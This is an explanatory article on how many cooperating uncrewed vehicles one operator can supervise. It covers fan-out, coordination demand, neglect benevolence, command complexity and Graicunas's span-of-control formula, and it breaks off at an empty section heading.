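# Coordination demand and span of control when uncrewed vehicles must cooperate

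## Fan-out and the ways vehicles can depend on one another

An uncrewed vehicle is an aircraft, boat, submarine or ground robot with nobody on board. It often takes several people to run one from a distance. *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) described this as the usual arrangement at the time and gave reasons, starting with cost, for having one person run several vehicles instead. An operator's span of control is the number of vehicles they can supervise with acceptable results. A simple model called fan-out predicts this number when each vehicle does a separate job.

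Many missions intended for these vehicles require them to work together. Aircraft may search an area jointly, ground robots may move in formation, or several vehicles may have to reach a target at the same moment. What one vehicle does then changes what the operator must do with the others, so a model built for separate jobs may not correctly predict how many vehicles one operator can control.

### Supervising instead of steering

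One person can run several vehicles only if they don't steer them. Goodrich (2013) quotes the engineer Thomas Sheridan's classic definition of teleoperation as "direct and continuous control" of a robot, which fully occupies the operator's hands and eyes. Sheridan's *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* describes the alternative, supervisory control, in which the operator gives the machine goals, constraints, plans and orders, and the machine carries them out using its own sensors and computing. It reports progress and difficulties, and sends raw sensor data if the operator asks for it. Sheridan models this on a human boss and subordinate, and notes that one command station can supervise many machines. Niemeyer (2016), in *Telerobotics*, places direct and supervisory control at opposite ends of a spectrum.

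Crandall and Cummings describe an operator's control of a vehicle as two loops. In the upper loop, the operator reads the vehicle's state from a display and sends it instructions. In the lower loop, the vehicle senses the world and acts on it. An operator with several vehicles can close the upper loop for only one at a time, and the others run on the lower loop alone until the operator returns to them.

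### Interaction time, neglect time and fan-out

Interaction time (IT) is how long an operator spends on a vehicle each time they attend to it. Neglect time (NT) is how long the vehicle can then run unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level.

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into looking over all the robots and choosing one, recalling what that robot was doing, working out what it should do next, and entering the command. In their experience, entering the command is a minor part when there are several robots, so most of the time goes to thinking.

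Neglect time depends on how much the vehicle can do for itself and on its surroundings, and it is shorter when the operator requires better performance. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) measured it with forty students who guided simulated robots through mazes. Depending on the session, students used a joystick, gave an instruction for the next junction ("turn left"), or set a list of waypoints. The experimenters interrupted the student's control for a randomly chosen interval, during which the student did arithmetic or guided a second robot, and recorded how far the first robot's performance had fallen. After 30 seconds without attention, a robot following waypoints was still working at about 40% of its capacity, while robots under the other two schemes had stopped or nearly stopped. Clutter and extra junctions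 shortened the time a robot could go unattended.

Fan-out (FO) combines the two durations:

FO = NT/IT + 1

Suppose each vehicle needs 10 seconds of attention and can then run alone for 50 seconds. While the first vehicle runs alone, the operator can attend to five others for 10 seconds each, so the operator can handle six vehicles in total, with no pause. Doubling the neglect time to 100 seconds raises the predicted number to eleven, and so does halving the interaction time to 5 seconds. In the formula, a better interface can therefore raise the number as much as a more capable vehicle.

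Crandall and Cummings credit the equation to Olsen and Goodrich, who derived it from the share of a person's time that one robot uses. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* defines that share as interaction effort divided by the sum of interaction effort and neglect time, where interaction effort is roughly interaction time. Fan-out is one divided by the share. In the example, each vehicle takes 10 seconds out of every 60, a sixth of the operator's time, so the operator can run six. A driver can neglect a car for almost no time, so the share is close to one and a person can drive only one car.

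Olsen and Wood use a slightly different formula, FO = AT/IT. Activity time (AT) is how long a vehicle works effectively after a command, until it stops making progress or receives a new command. It is related to neglect time by AT = O × IT + NT, where O is the fraction of the interaction time during which the vehicle is also working. O is 1 for a car, which moves while its driver steers, and 0 for a factory robot, which stands idle while someone sets it up and then runs for days or months. If the six vehicles in the example keep moving while they take instructions, activity time is 60 seconds and both formulas give six. If each one stops for instructions, activity time is 50 seconds and Olsen and Wood's formula gives five, because the operator still serves six vehicles but one of them is always standing still.

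They made the change because their advance estimates of neglect time were too long, whereas they could read activity time from the log. The estimates were too long because people stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, and gave short, safe goals to robots they did not trust.

For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues replace the ratio with a test of whether each vehicle's neglect time is long enough for the operator to deal with all the others. For example, an operator can manage three vehicles that need 10, 10 and 20 seconds of attention and can run alone for 50, 30 and 25 seconds, respectively. If a fourth vehicle that needs 10 seconds joins them, the second would have to wait 40 seconds, but it can run alone for only 30.

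### The independence assumption

All these calculations assume that the vehicles are independent of one another, as the researchers who developed them acknowledged. Crandall and colleagues present fan-out as an upper bound for "independent, homogeneous robots". A footnote defines independence to mean that one robot cannot do another's job and that "the performance of one robot does not depend on the performance of another". They predict a team's performance by adding up the performances of its members, and they note that this is valid only if the robots are independent. Olsen and Wood were likewise looking for laws about "multiple independent robot agents".

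Crandall and Cummings assume that the robots' tasks are independent. Their diagram of an operator with two robots includes a line joining the robots to represent the effect one may have on the other. They suggest that existing measures might capture this effect or that it might need its own class of measures, but they set it aside because the link has no effect when tasks are independent. They leave robots with dependent tasks to future work.

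The clause about one robot doing another's job mattered in one of the 2005 experiments. Crandall and colleagues had 24 people each run three simulated robots, with three goals on the map at any time and any robot free to collect any goal. They had predicted completion times from robots that each had their own goal. In the more complex mazes, people whose robots needed an instruction at every junction finished much faster than predicted. Overloaded operators had spread the robots over the map, waited for a goal to appear near one, and ignored robots in regions where nothing was happening. Dependence between vehicles can therefore reduce the operator's work, at least when the vehicles are interchangeable.

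### Three kinds of dependence

Two small aircraft searching a valley for a lost walker can each fly their own pattern without minute-to-minute reference to the other, but they still depend on one another because they divide the area between them. A strip that one has covered is less useful for the other to search, and a strip that each leaves to the other goes unsearched. Sometimes putting the vehicles in separate places removes the problem. *A Simplified Taxonomy of Command and Control Structures for Robot Teams* (Grabowski and Christiansen, 2005) gives the example of the Minnesota Scouts, robots the size of a drinks can that send video to an operator and exchange nothing among themselves. An operator running several in the same space would have to coordinate them, so it is more manageable to put them in different places.

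A vehicle may instead need another's result. For example, a ground vehicle may drive out to inspect a damaged stretch of pipeline that an aircraft has found. If the aircraft is late, the ground vehicle may have nothing useful to do even though it is working properly. Korsah, Stentz and Dias (2011), in *Bounded Optimal Team Coordination with Temporal Constraints and Delay Penalties*, model such cases with ordering rules (this task before that one) and a penalty for the time a vehicle spends waiting.

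Vehicles depend on one another most closely when they must continuously adjust to each other. For example, when two ground robots push a long box, one at each end, the box swings round if either gets ahead, so the right speed for each robot depends at every moment on what the other is doing. Vehicles in close formation depend on one another in the same way. A simultaneous attack can resemble either this or the pipeline case. The vehicles may fly far apart on different routes, but a delay to one changes the right speed for all the rest, and the corrections become more urgent as the arrival time approaches.

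### How the theory of task allocation sorts these cases

Roboticists have studied the same dependences as a problem of deciding which robot should do which task. *A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems* (Gerkey and Matarić, 2004) gives the standard classification. It separates tasks that need exactly one robot from those that can need several, robots that do one task at a time from those that can do more, and allocations that plan ahead from those that deal only with the present. When every task needs one robot and every robot does one task, a computer can find the best assignment quickly; in the paper, one matched 300 robots to 300 tasks in under a second. Tasks for several robots are much harder to allocate. A group's value is not the sum of its members' values, since a group that lacks a necessary sensor is useless however good its robots are, and no efficient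 general method is known for choosing the best groups.

Box pushing is clearly a task for several robots. The valley search and the pipeline inspection are harder to classify, because each sector or inspection is a job for one vehicle but the jobs affect one another. Gerkey and Matarić acknowledge that their scheme does not cover such cases. They call the independence of tasks "a strong assumption" that excludes, among other cases, joint exploration of unknown ground and tasks that must run in sequence or in parallel. They observe that linked tasks could be bundled into a single large task for a group, but that the difficulty would then lie in working out what each possible group is worth.

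In *A comprehensive taxonomy for multi-robot task allocation*, Korsah, Stentz and Dias (2013) argued that realistic problems increasingly involved the linked tasks that the older scheme excluded, so that scheme no longer sufficed. They added a classification with four types of dependence, which Sims (2022) lists in a review of the field.

| Class | What a vehicle's value for a task depends on | Example |
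|---|---|---|
| No dependency | That vehicle and that task alone | Each aircraft photographs one bridge |
| In-schedule dependency | The other tasks on the same vehicle's list | One aircraft photographs five bridges, and the cost of reaching each depends on where it was before |
| Cross-schedule dependency | What other vehicles do, and when | A ground vehicle waits for an aircraft's report |
| Complex dependency | What other vehicles do, and how the team chooses to divide the job | One large vehicle or three small ones could clear a road, and the choice alters every vehicle's schedule |

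Fan-out still applies to the first two classes, because an awkward route for one aircraft changes only that aircraft's neglect time. With cross-schedule dependencies, one vehicle's performance depends on another's, so the definition in Crandall and colleagues' footnote no longer holds.

### Tight and weak cooperation

The valley search and the box both involve cross-schedule dependencies, but they are very different to supervise because they differ in how often the vehicles must respond to each other, which the classes do not take into account. Cooperation is tight when each vehicle's next action depends immediately on its partner's, as with the box. It is weak when the vehicles need only occasional adjustment to one another, as in the search, where an operator might check the coverage every few minutes and move a boundary. The pipeline inspection is weak if the ground vehicle has all afternoon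 to get there, but it would become tight if the interval between the two vehicles' actions were only a few seconds, so the difference between tight and weak is one of degree.

How much work tight cooperation creates for the operator depends on who or what adjusts the robots to one another. Grabowski and Christiansen arranged eight robot teams by the mechanism that coordinates them. At the low end, the surroundings coordinate the robots. For example, robots that each follow a chemical plume towards its source end up moving as a group without exchanging messages. In the middle, a central party, often a person, pools the information and directs the robots. At the high end, the robots carry models of the mission or of their teammates. Two robots that keep the box straight by themselves still cooperate tightly, but the operator may have to give only one command. If the operator has to keep it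 straight, the work takes up neglect time that was counted as available for other vehicles in calculating fan-out. Coordination demand measures how much of that time is used, and command complexity describes how the operator's effort grows with the size of the team.

Whether vehicles are alike is separate from whether they depend on one another. Grabowski and Christiansen call a team homogeneous if its robots are identical and heterogeneous if they are of different types. In a homogeneous team, a robot's record of its own abilities also describes its teammates, and the coordinator only needs to know which robot is free. In a heterogeneous team, the coordinator also needs to know which robots can do the task. Such differences often create dependence, but not always. An aircraft that can find damage may be unable to inspect it closely, and so depend on another vehicle. A helicopter and a boat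 that patrol separate stretches of coast, however, form a heterogeneous team with no dependence, and the feasibility test for mixed teams applies to them unchanged.

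## Why fan-out overestimates capacity when vehicles depend on one another

The fan-out formula uses only an interaction time and a neglect time, and it assumes that both are properties of a single vehicle. Each new vehicle then adds the same amount of work, so the operator runs out of time at a predictable number. When vehicles cooperate, how long one can run alone depends on what its partner does, and the operator spends some of the apparently free time on the partner. A vehicle waiting for the operator can stop others, and a badly timed command can do more harm than no command. In most of these cases one person can run fewer vehicles than the formula predicts, although in the experiment with interchangeable robots collecting goals, one person could run more. Part of the shortfall is unrelated to cooperation, because people also misjudge how long an independent vehicle can run alone.

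### A partner can end the neglect time

Crandall and colleagues derived neglect time from curves that plot a robot's expected performance against the time since the operator turned away. The curve is almost vertical for a robot under joystick control, which fails as soon as the operator looks elsewhere, and flat for a fully autonomous one. The curves change with the complexity of the surroundings, but they don't represent other robots.

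The data collection also excluded most interaction between robots. The curves used to predict the performance of three-robot teams came from thirteen people, who sometimes guided a second robot while not attending to the first. Each robot had its own goal, and the only link between them was that two robots uncovered the map faster than one.

Suppose two robots are pushing a box, and the left one could push in a straight line for 50 seconds without help. After 10 seconds, the right one stops. The left robot keeps pushing as instructed, and its own performance curve would show no decline, but it is now turning the box. Its instructions are wrong, so the operator has to return after 10 seconds instead of 50.

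A longer neglect time for the left robot would raise the formula's prediction but would not help the operator. Even if the robot could push straight for 100 seconds, it would still need attention after 10 unless it could detect that its partner had stopped and respond, and a test with one robot cannot measure that ability. Accepting worse performance lengthens neglect time for an independent vehicle, but it gains the operator little time here because the box starts to turn as soon as one robot stops.

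Fan-out also assumes that the operator attends to the vehicles one after another. Tight cooperation rules this out, because the operator must either control both robots at once or switch rapidly between them. In weak cooperation, such as a joint search, the operator may still work roughly this way, while also keeping the search patterns from overlapping. The formula may then remain useful for comparing designs even if its estimates are inaccurate. In the goal-collecting experiment, where the robots were not fully independent, Crandall and colleagues predicted some completion times badly but ranked the team configurations in almost the right order.

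### Occupied time and coordination demand

An extension of the neglect-time model divides a vehicle's neglect time into two parts. Occupied time (OT) is the part the operator must spend keeping the vehicle's partners coordinated with it. Free time (FT) is the rest, which is available for anything else, including unrelated vehicles.

Suppose the operator has just finished with one vehicle of a pair. There may be some free time, after which the operator turns to the partner and adjusts it to match. Those seconds are occupied time for the first vehicle and interaction time for the partner. More free time may follow before the first vehicle needs attention again. Since neglect time can contain several such pieces, the definitions use sums:

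NT = ΣOT + ΣFT

Coordination demand (CD) is occupied time as a share of neglect time:

CD = ΣOT/NT = 1 − ΣFT/NT

It is 0 when the partners need nothing and 1 when they need every second that the first vehicle can spare. A second measure, team attention demand (TAD), is the share of the operator's whole time that the team takes:

TAD = (IT + ΣOT)/(IT + NT)

Without the occupied time, TAD would be the share of the operator's time that one independent vehicle takes, which Crandall and colleagues call robot attention demand. One divided by robot attention demand gives fan-out. Similarly, one divided by TAD gives the number of cooperating teams an operator has time for.

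In the earlier example, an interaction time of 10 seconds and a neglect time of 50 seconds gave a fan-out of six. Suppose each vehicle now has a partner that needs two 10-second interactions during those 50 seconds, both timed to the first vehicle's movements. For example, the first might be an aircraft flying a search leg, and the second an aircraft that has to turn when the first does. Occupied time is 20 seconds, so CD is 20/50, or 0.4. TAD is (10 + 20)/(10 + 50), or 0.5. Each pair takes half of the operator's time, so the operator can run two pairs, which is four vehicles instead of six.

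The number of interactions that the partner needs makes a large difference:

| Partner's interactions during each neglect time | OT | CD | TAD | Pairs | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 s | 0.2 | 0.33 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 20 s | 0.4 | 0.50 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 30 s | 0.6 | 0.67 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 40 s | 0.8 | 0.83 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 50 s | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1 | 2 |

With one interaction, capacity is the same as fan-out predicts, even though coordination demand is above zero, because the partner would have needed 10 seconds in every minute anyway and cooperation only fixes when it gets them. Capacity falls when cooperation adds interactions that the partner would not otherwise have needed. With three interactions, the operator can run only one pair, and the remaining 20 seconds in every minute are too few for a second pair but enough for two independent vehicles. At a coordination demand of 1, the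 operator has no time left over and can run only one pair, as was the case for people who steered both robots by hand in a simulated box-pushing experiment.

Coordination demand (CD) can differ between the two members of a pair. Suppose that in each minute the operator attends to the first vehicle at the start and to its partner 20 and 40 seconds later, for 10 seconds each time. The partner runs alone for 10 seconds and then for 30, although it could run for 50 each time if it were operating independently. During those 40 seconds the operator spends 10 on the first vehicle, so the partner's CD is 10/40, or 0.25, against 0.4 for the first vehicle. TAD is 0.5 calculated from either vehicle, because it measures the pair's whole demand. The partner's shortened neglect time and the first vehicle's occupied time both describe the same work by the operator, so subtracting both from capacity would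 count that work twice.

Even the figure of four vehicles is optimistic, because it depends on when the interactions occur. If the first pair needs the operator at 0, 20 and 40 seconds, a second pair that starts 10 seconds later needs attention at 10, 30 and 50, and the two fit together with no time to spare. If the second pair's partner instead needs attention 20 and 30 seconds after its leader does, the two pairs clash no matter when the operator starts the second. CD and TAD are the same in both cases, because they measure how much of the operator's time a team takes, not whether that time is available when the team needs it.

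### One vehicle's wait can stop the others

In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) distinguish three reasons why vehicles often have to wait for the operator. The operator needs time to work out and enter a command, may be busy with another vehicle, or may not have noticed that a vehicle needs anything. They found that delays from not noticing were enough on their own to cut estimated capacity by 36% compared with a model without waiting. The system they tested was highly automated and used "management by exception", in which the operator steps in only when something needs correcting, so it should have removed most of the other waiting.

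A vehicle waiting for the operator delays only its own work if it operates independently, but it can hold up the whole team if the vehicles cooperate. As a rough illustration, suppose that each of four vehicles waits for the operator 10% of the time, at random moments. If they work separately, they complete 90% of the work they could do without delays. If they must stay in formation and all stop when one stops, they move only when none is waiting, which is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66% of the time. A pair would move 81% of the time.

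This loss is smaller when there is slack between the vehicles, as in the pipeline inspection with an afternoon to spare, or when a waiting vehicle can do useful work, even at a reduced standard.

Delays can also cause further delays. After a formation stops, the operator may have to restart several vehicles together, which adds to occupied time. In the illustration with two pairs, the operator has no free time, so if the first pair takes 10 seconds longer than planned, the second pair's timed command goes out late. Its vehicles then drift out of step and need an extra correction, which delays the first pair again. An operator with one pair and two independent vehicles could absorb the same overrun by leaving the independent vehicles alone slightly longer. Planning for the largest number of cooperating vehicles that fits the operator's schedule is therefore risky.

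Olsen and Wood's version of fan-out, which takes activity time from the log, would partly reflect the dependence between vehicles. When a vehicle halts because its partner has stopped, its logged activity time is shorter, so the calculated fan-out is lower. That figure would describe the logged team but would be a poor guide to a larger one, because activity time would shrink further as the queue for the operator grew.

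### When attention does harm

Crandall and colleagues define interaction time as the time an operator needs to bring a robot to peak performance, so in the fan-out formula interaction always helps. They concede in a footnote that interaction can sometimes lower performance, and their curves could show this, but the fan-out ratio does not account for it. This matters a good deal for swarms, which are large groups of vehicles that coordinate among themselves and take commands as a group.

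Many swarms move by a rule in which each robot keeps adjusting its heading to match its neighbours'. The robots respond imperfectly to a new command, so they need several rounds of adjustment to agree on a heading. If another command comes before they agree, they start the next turn pointing in different directions, and the swarm may break apart. The operator therefore sometimes does better to wait before giving the next command, which is called neglect benevolence. *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015) describes it as in some sense the converse of the idea behind neglect time, that a robot performs worse the longer the operator leaves it alone.

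The main experimental evidence comes from *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012). Twenty-one participants each guided a swarm of 40 simulated robots around an area 100 metres square to find 40 targets. A target counted as found only when at least six robots detected it at once, so a scattered swarm was of little use. Participants gave the swarm a heading, which each robot received with a random error. Every two seconds, each robot turned to the average heading of itself and its neighbours within four metres. Participants could also switch on a rule that drew distant neighbours together and pushed crowded ones apart.

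Each person did the task three times: with no communication delay, with a 10-second delay in each direction, and with the same delay plus a display that predicted where the robots would be 20 seconds later. The researchers measured the swarm's cohesion using a number from graph theory that is zero when the group has split and larger when robots have more neighbours in range.

| Condition | Average number of commands | Connectivity | Targets found |
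|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 27.81 | 0.084 | 19.86 |
| Delay | 17.76 | 0.111 | 16.71 |
| Delay with predictive display | 18.86 | 0.116 | 18.86 |

The delay made people wait to see what a command had done before giving another, and the swarm held together better. With the delay alone, the swarm found significantly fewer targets than with no delay, and with the predictive display it found about the same number. Kolling and colleagues cite early target-searching work of this kind as evidence that commands given too often lower performance. In these results, frequent commands went with a looser swarm but not with fewer targets. The delay also left operators with an out-of-date picture, which probably hurt their search separately from any effect of waiting. A better test would vary only how long operators wait between commands.

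Participants who applied the cohesion rule after most heading commands swept more ground with at least six robots together, but their swarms strayed further from the intended heading. Those who seldom applied it got their swarms to agree on a heading more often. The two groups found about the same number of targets. Walker and colleagues conclude that operators developed two different strategies around neglect benevolence and could do well with either.

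The theoretical case is firmer. Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) formally defined neglect benevolence in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*. According to Kolling and colleagues, Nagavalli's group also proved that it occurs in linear time-invariant systems (systems that respond in proportion to their inputs and in the same way at all times) and developed an algorithm for finding the best time to give a command.

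Waiting before sending a command can get even a single vehicle to its goal sooner. Suppose a vehicle moves at a speed proportional to its distance from its goal, 10 metres per second at 10 metres and 1 metre per second at 1 metre. It is at the 10-metre mark, heading for zero, when the operator decides to send it to the 2-metre mark instead. If the operator redirects it at once, it slows down as it approaches and takes about 4.4 seconds to come within 10 centimetres of the mark. If the operator waits 1.6 seconds, the vehicle reaches the 2-metre mark at the higher speed set by the more distant goal, and a command at that moment stops it there.

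People can learn this kind of timing. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015), participants watched a swarm move into one formation and chose when to send it to another, aiming to reach the second as soon as possible. The earliest moment to send the command was not always the best. Participants learned to approximate the best moment, and displays showing how closely the robots agreed could improve their performance.

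*Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (2020) reviews earlier foraging experiments in which full autonomy worked best in simple surroundings, but swarms needed an operator's help where there were many obstacles and narrow passages. Even there, too much control lowered performance because it kept the automation from working.

Neglect benevolence affects the span of control less obviously than occupied time does. A swarm that is better off alone for a while leaves the operator free for other things, which could raise the number of groups one person can run. But neglect time sets only a latest moment for the operator's return, and neglect benevolence adds an earliest one. An operator with several groups then has to reach each of them within a window, and the windows may overlap. An operator who follows the logic of fan-out and fills every spare second with another visit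 would give some commands too early. In a conference talk, Sycara (2016) contrasted the assumption that neglect lowers performance with the observation that delaying input to a swarm may raise it, and described fan-out as an upper bound.

### Misjudging a vehicle's own ability

The remaining cause is the operator's judgement, which affects fan-out whether or not vehicles have partners. Neglect time is supposed to describe a vehicle, but in practice it also depends on when the operator decides to go back to the vehicle. That is why Olsen and Wood's advance estimates of neglect time were too long. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) includes this judgement in the model by splitting neglect time into how long a robot can work by itself and how long the operator estimates it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit, called potential fan-out. Actual fan-out falls further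 below this limit as the gap between the operator's estimate and the robot's ability grows.

Capacity falls if the operator either underestimates or overestimates how long robots can work alone. With the earlier figures, six independent robots each need 10 seconds of attention, can work alone for 50, and keep working while they take instructions. If the operator believes they can work alone for only 30 seconds, the operator instructs four, thinks the first is about to run out of work, and goes back to it. The last two robots never get any work, so four are active. If the operator believes they can work alone for 80 seconds, all six get instructions in the first minute, but the operator then waits another 30 seconds before returning to the first. Each robot works for 60 seconds out of every 90, so four are active on average.

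*A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) describes two simulations for this kind of research. Both are versions of an escape-room game in which a player sends robots to find keys and carry them to locks before time runs out. In the first version, the robots travel in straight lines, so the program can calculate exactly how long each one will be busy. The player estimates how long a robot will work, and a countdown based on that estimate helps the player keep track. The player cannot watch the robots continuously between interactions, so monitoring does not distort the measured interaction time. The simulation records how many robots are active each second, and the researchers compare this count with the predictions of fan-out models.

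The second version adds walls, other traffic and queues of tasks. Robots may have to change their route, so the program can only estimate how long a robot would have worked if the player had not interrupted it. The estimate is the time the robot had already worked plus the time the rest of its planned path would have taken.

In Perkins and colleagues' validation study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people kept working, and their new model was more accurate. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) reports a second study, with a different test domain and more uncertainty about what the robots would encounter, in which the new model was again more accurate. After correction for measurement error, its predictions stayed below an upper limit, which the older models lack.

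*A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) extends the model from one-to-one commands to commands that address several robots at once, which older fan-out models cannot represent. Across three experiments, the number of robots a person could run depended on how well the operator's pattern of attention matched what the robots could do, and greater autonomy alone was not enough. Perkins found that group commands were necessary for large teams but measurably reduced the operator's ability to observe or direct any one robot, and that this loss grew with the number of robots handled together.

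A group command gives up the individual view and control of each vehicle, and this loss may matter more for cooperating vehicles than for independent ones. If the vehicles coordinate themselves, the operator rarely needs to reach one of them alone, and a single command can considerably reduce the time the operator is occupied. Otherwise, the operator needs that individual view and control.

### How much each cause explains

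None of these experiments measures how much of the error comes from cooperation and how much from misjudgement, and the illustrative figures suggest that no fixed split exists. Cooperation with a CD of 0.4 reduces the number of vehicles an operator can control from six to four. An operator who believes that a robot can work for 30 seconds when it can work for 50 also ends up with four. When both apply, the operator returns to each pair's leader after 30 seconds, while the partner still needs its two interactions. Each pair then takes 30 of every 40 seconds, so the operator can control only one pair, or two vehicles. In this case each cause accounts for two of the four lost vehicles, whichever one the analyst removes first.

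How much of the shortfall from fan-out is due to cooperation depends on coordination demand. In the table's row for a CD of 0.2, cooperation does not reduce capacity, so any shortfall must come from the operator's misjudgement or from waiting. At a CD of 1, the operator never leaves the pair, so there is no neglect time to misjudge and cooperation accounts for nearly all of the shortfall. In between, the causes may be of similar size. The 36% loss that Cummings and Mitchell attribute to slow noticing does not depend on cooperation, yet it is close to the one-third loss in the illustration with two pairs. A one-third shortfall in a real team is therefore weak evidence that its vehicles are hard to coordinate.

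The escape-room simulations cannot settle the question, because their tasks are not independent. Some keys lie behind doors that other keys open, so one robot's errand can depend on another's. In the second version, robots sometimes block the only path, and the player has to clear their instructions and sort them out. The time this takes is effectively occupied time, though it is not called that. The count of active robots also treats any activity as acceptable performance, so a robot fetching a key that is not needed yet counts as much as one opening the last door. However, the robots never have to move in step, so the simulations lack the tight cooperation that reduces fan-out most.

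To separate the causes, an experimenter would need to have the same people operate the same vehicles through the same interface twice, once with a separate job for each vehicle and once with a joint job, and record the operators' estimates and the time they spend on each vehicle. If the estimates were equally good in both conditions, any drop in the number of working vehicles during the joint job would be due to cooperation.

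## How operator effort grows with the number of cooperating vehicles

Coordination demand describes a team of a fixed size, but a designer also needs to know how the operator's effort changes as the team grows. Each new vehicle may bring its own work and add to the work of coordinating the others. Michael Lewis, Katia Sycara, Paul Scerri and Jijun Wang proposed a classification called command complexity, which sorts forms of control by how the operator's effort grows with the number of vehicles, n. They took the idea from computer science, where analysts classify a procedure by how its running time grows with the size of the problem. A procedure that works on small problems can be too slow to use on slightly larger ones, and a way of controlling vehicles may similarly become unworkable when a few more are added.

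### One map, three kinds of command

Sycara and Lewis, in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, illustrate the classification with three jobs for someone directing several uncrewed aircraft from a map display. One is to draw the boundary of an area to search. If software then divides the area among the aircraft, drawing the boundary takes the same effort for forty aircraft as for four, which makes it O(1), or constant effort.

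When an operator sets waypoints for each aircraft in turn, eight routes take about twice as long as four, so effort grows in proportion to the number of aircraft, or O(n). Fan-out calculations assume this linear growth.

The remaining job is to choose waypoints so that several aircraft attack at the same moment. Sycara and Lewis classify it as O(>n), meaning that operator effort grows faster than the number of vehicles. This class includes any such growth, from slightly faster than proportional to exponential.

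The extra effort comes from the links between vehicles. If a headwind delays one aircraft by a minute and it cannot catch up, the operator has to delay all the others by a minute too, perhaps by lengthening their routes. A longer route may then cross another aircraft's path, and fixing that changes an arrival time again. Sycara and Lewis call these "cascading demands" and describe the same effect in box pushing, where each correction to one robot requires a correction to the other.

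The table roughly illustrates how differently operator effort can grow with the number of vehicles. It gives the average number of corrections needed in ten minutes under three assumptions about how the vehicles affect one another. In all three cases, something disturbs each vehicle once every ten minutes and each correction takes the operator 10 seconds, so 60 corrections fill the ten minutes.

| Vehicles | The operator corrects only the disturbed vehicle | The operator corrects all its partners instead | The operator corrects only the disturbed vehicle, but each correction has a 10% chance of disturbing each partner |
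|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 5.7 |
| 6 | 6 | 30 | 12 |
| 8 | 8 | 56 | 27 |
| 10 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 11 | 11 | 110 | no limit |

One operator could run 60 vehicles under the first assumption, eight under the second and nine under the third. The last column models a cascade, in which correcting one vehicle can disturb its partners, which then need correcting too. With eight vehicles, each correction disturbs 0.7 partners on average, so one initial disturbance leads to about 3.3 corrections. With eleven, each correction causes one more on average and the work never ends. Sycara and Lewis likewise write that tasks in this class could demand "arbitrarily large control effort". A designer who tested only teams of two and four vehicles would see very little of this growth.

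### Graicunas's count of relationships

V. A. Graicunas, a management consultant in Paris, published a similar argument about managing people in March 1933, according to *The Span of Control and the Formulas of V.A. Graicunas* (Nickols, 2011). Gulick, Urwick and colleagues (1937) reprinted it in *Papers on the Science of Administration*.

Graicunas begins with a manager, Tom, who supervises Dick and Harry. Tom has a direct relationship with each. He also has to deal with Dick in Harry's presence and with Harry in Dick's, and people behave differently in company. For the two to work together in his absence, he must also consider what Dick thinks of Harry and what Harry thinks of Dick. That makes six relationships for two subordinates.

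With n subordinates there are n direct relationships and n(n − 1) between one subordinate and another. Tom may also meet each subordinate in the company of any selection of the others, which adds n(2^(n−1) − 1). The total is

n(2^(n−1) + n − 1)

This gives 44 relationships for four subordinates, 100 for five, 222 for six and 24,708 for twelve. Graicunas concluded that a manager should have at most five direct subordinates and probably only four.

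That limit comes from an assumption, however, not from the formula. Graicunas assumed that a supervisor can watch at most 12 relationships between subordinates and 28 involving groups, which are exactly the numbers that four subordinates generate. The formula shows that the count rises steeply, and five subordinates would generate 20 and 75. The limit of four fits the practical experience he cites, including General Sir Ian Hamilton's view that the average brain can handle three to six others.

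Lyndall Urwick, who co-edited the 1937 volume, restated the rule in *The Manager's Span of Control* (1956), limiting direct supervision to five or at most six people "whose work interlocks". This limit does not cover subordinates who work independently, which is how fan-out assumes vehicles operate. Graicunas made the same exception, noting that a British divisional commander in the First World War had six direct subordinates, but that three of them led infantry brigades with no regular dealings with one another.

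Even when subordinates' work interlocks, the formula overstates the manager's work because it counts every possible relationship and weights them all equally. Graicunas used equal weights because he saw no way to assign comparable ones. Of the 222 relationships for six subordinates, 186 are between the manager and someone in a particular group, and many of those groups may never meet. Subordinates also settle much among themselves, so a relationship between two of them can reduce the manager's work.

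Graicunas's total is a larger overstatement for vehicles. Six robots driving in a line, each keeping its distance from the one ahead, have five links to maintain, and a seventh robot adds one more. An operator who adjusted every gap by hand would be supervising tight cooperation, but the number of links would still grow almost in proportion to the number of robots. Growth is faster when one vehicle's delay affects all the rest, as in a simultaneous attack. The number of ordered pairs then grows roughly with the square of the number of vehicles, which is still far slower than the growth of Graicunas's total.

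A better estimate would count only the demands that reach the supervisor. A RAND study, *Application of queuing theory to the "span of control"*, does this by treating the supervisor as a server and the workers as a waiting line. The estimate then depends on how often workers need the supervisor and for how long, much as in fan-out.

Evidence from companies cannot easily settle the limit, partly because people define the span differently. In Ernest Dale's survey of 100 organisations, most had more than six people under the chief executive, but Urwick still defended his rule in 1956. *Defining the Span of Control* measures the span by how close the contact is between a superior and subordinates, and its averages vary widely with the definition used. If we only count subordinates, a person who reports to a chief executive once a month counts the same as a vehicle that needs a correction every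 20 seconds.

### Whether anyone has measured the growth

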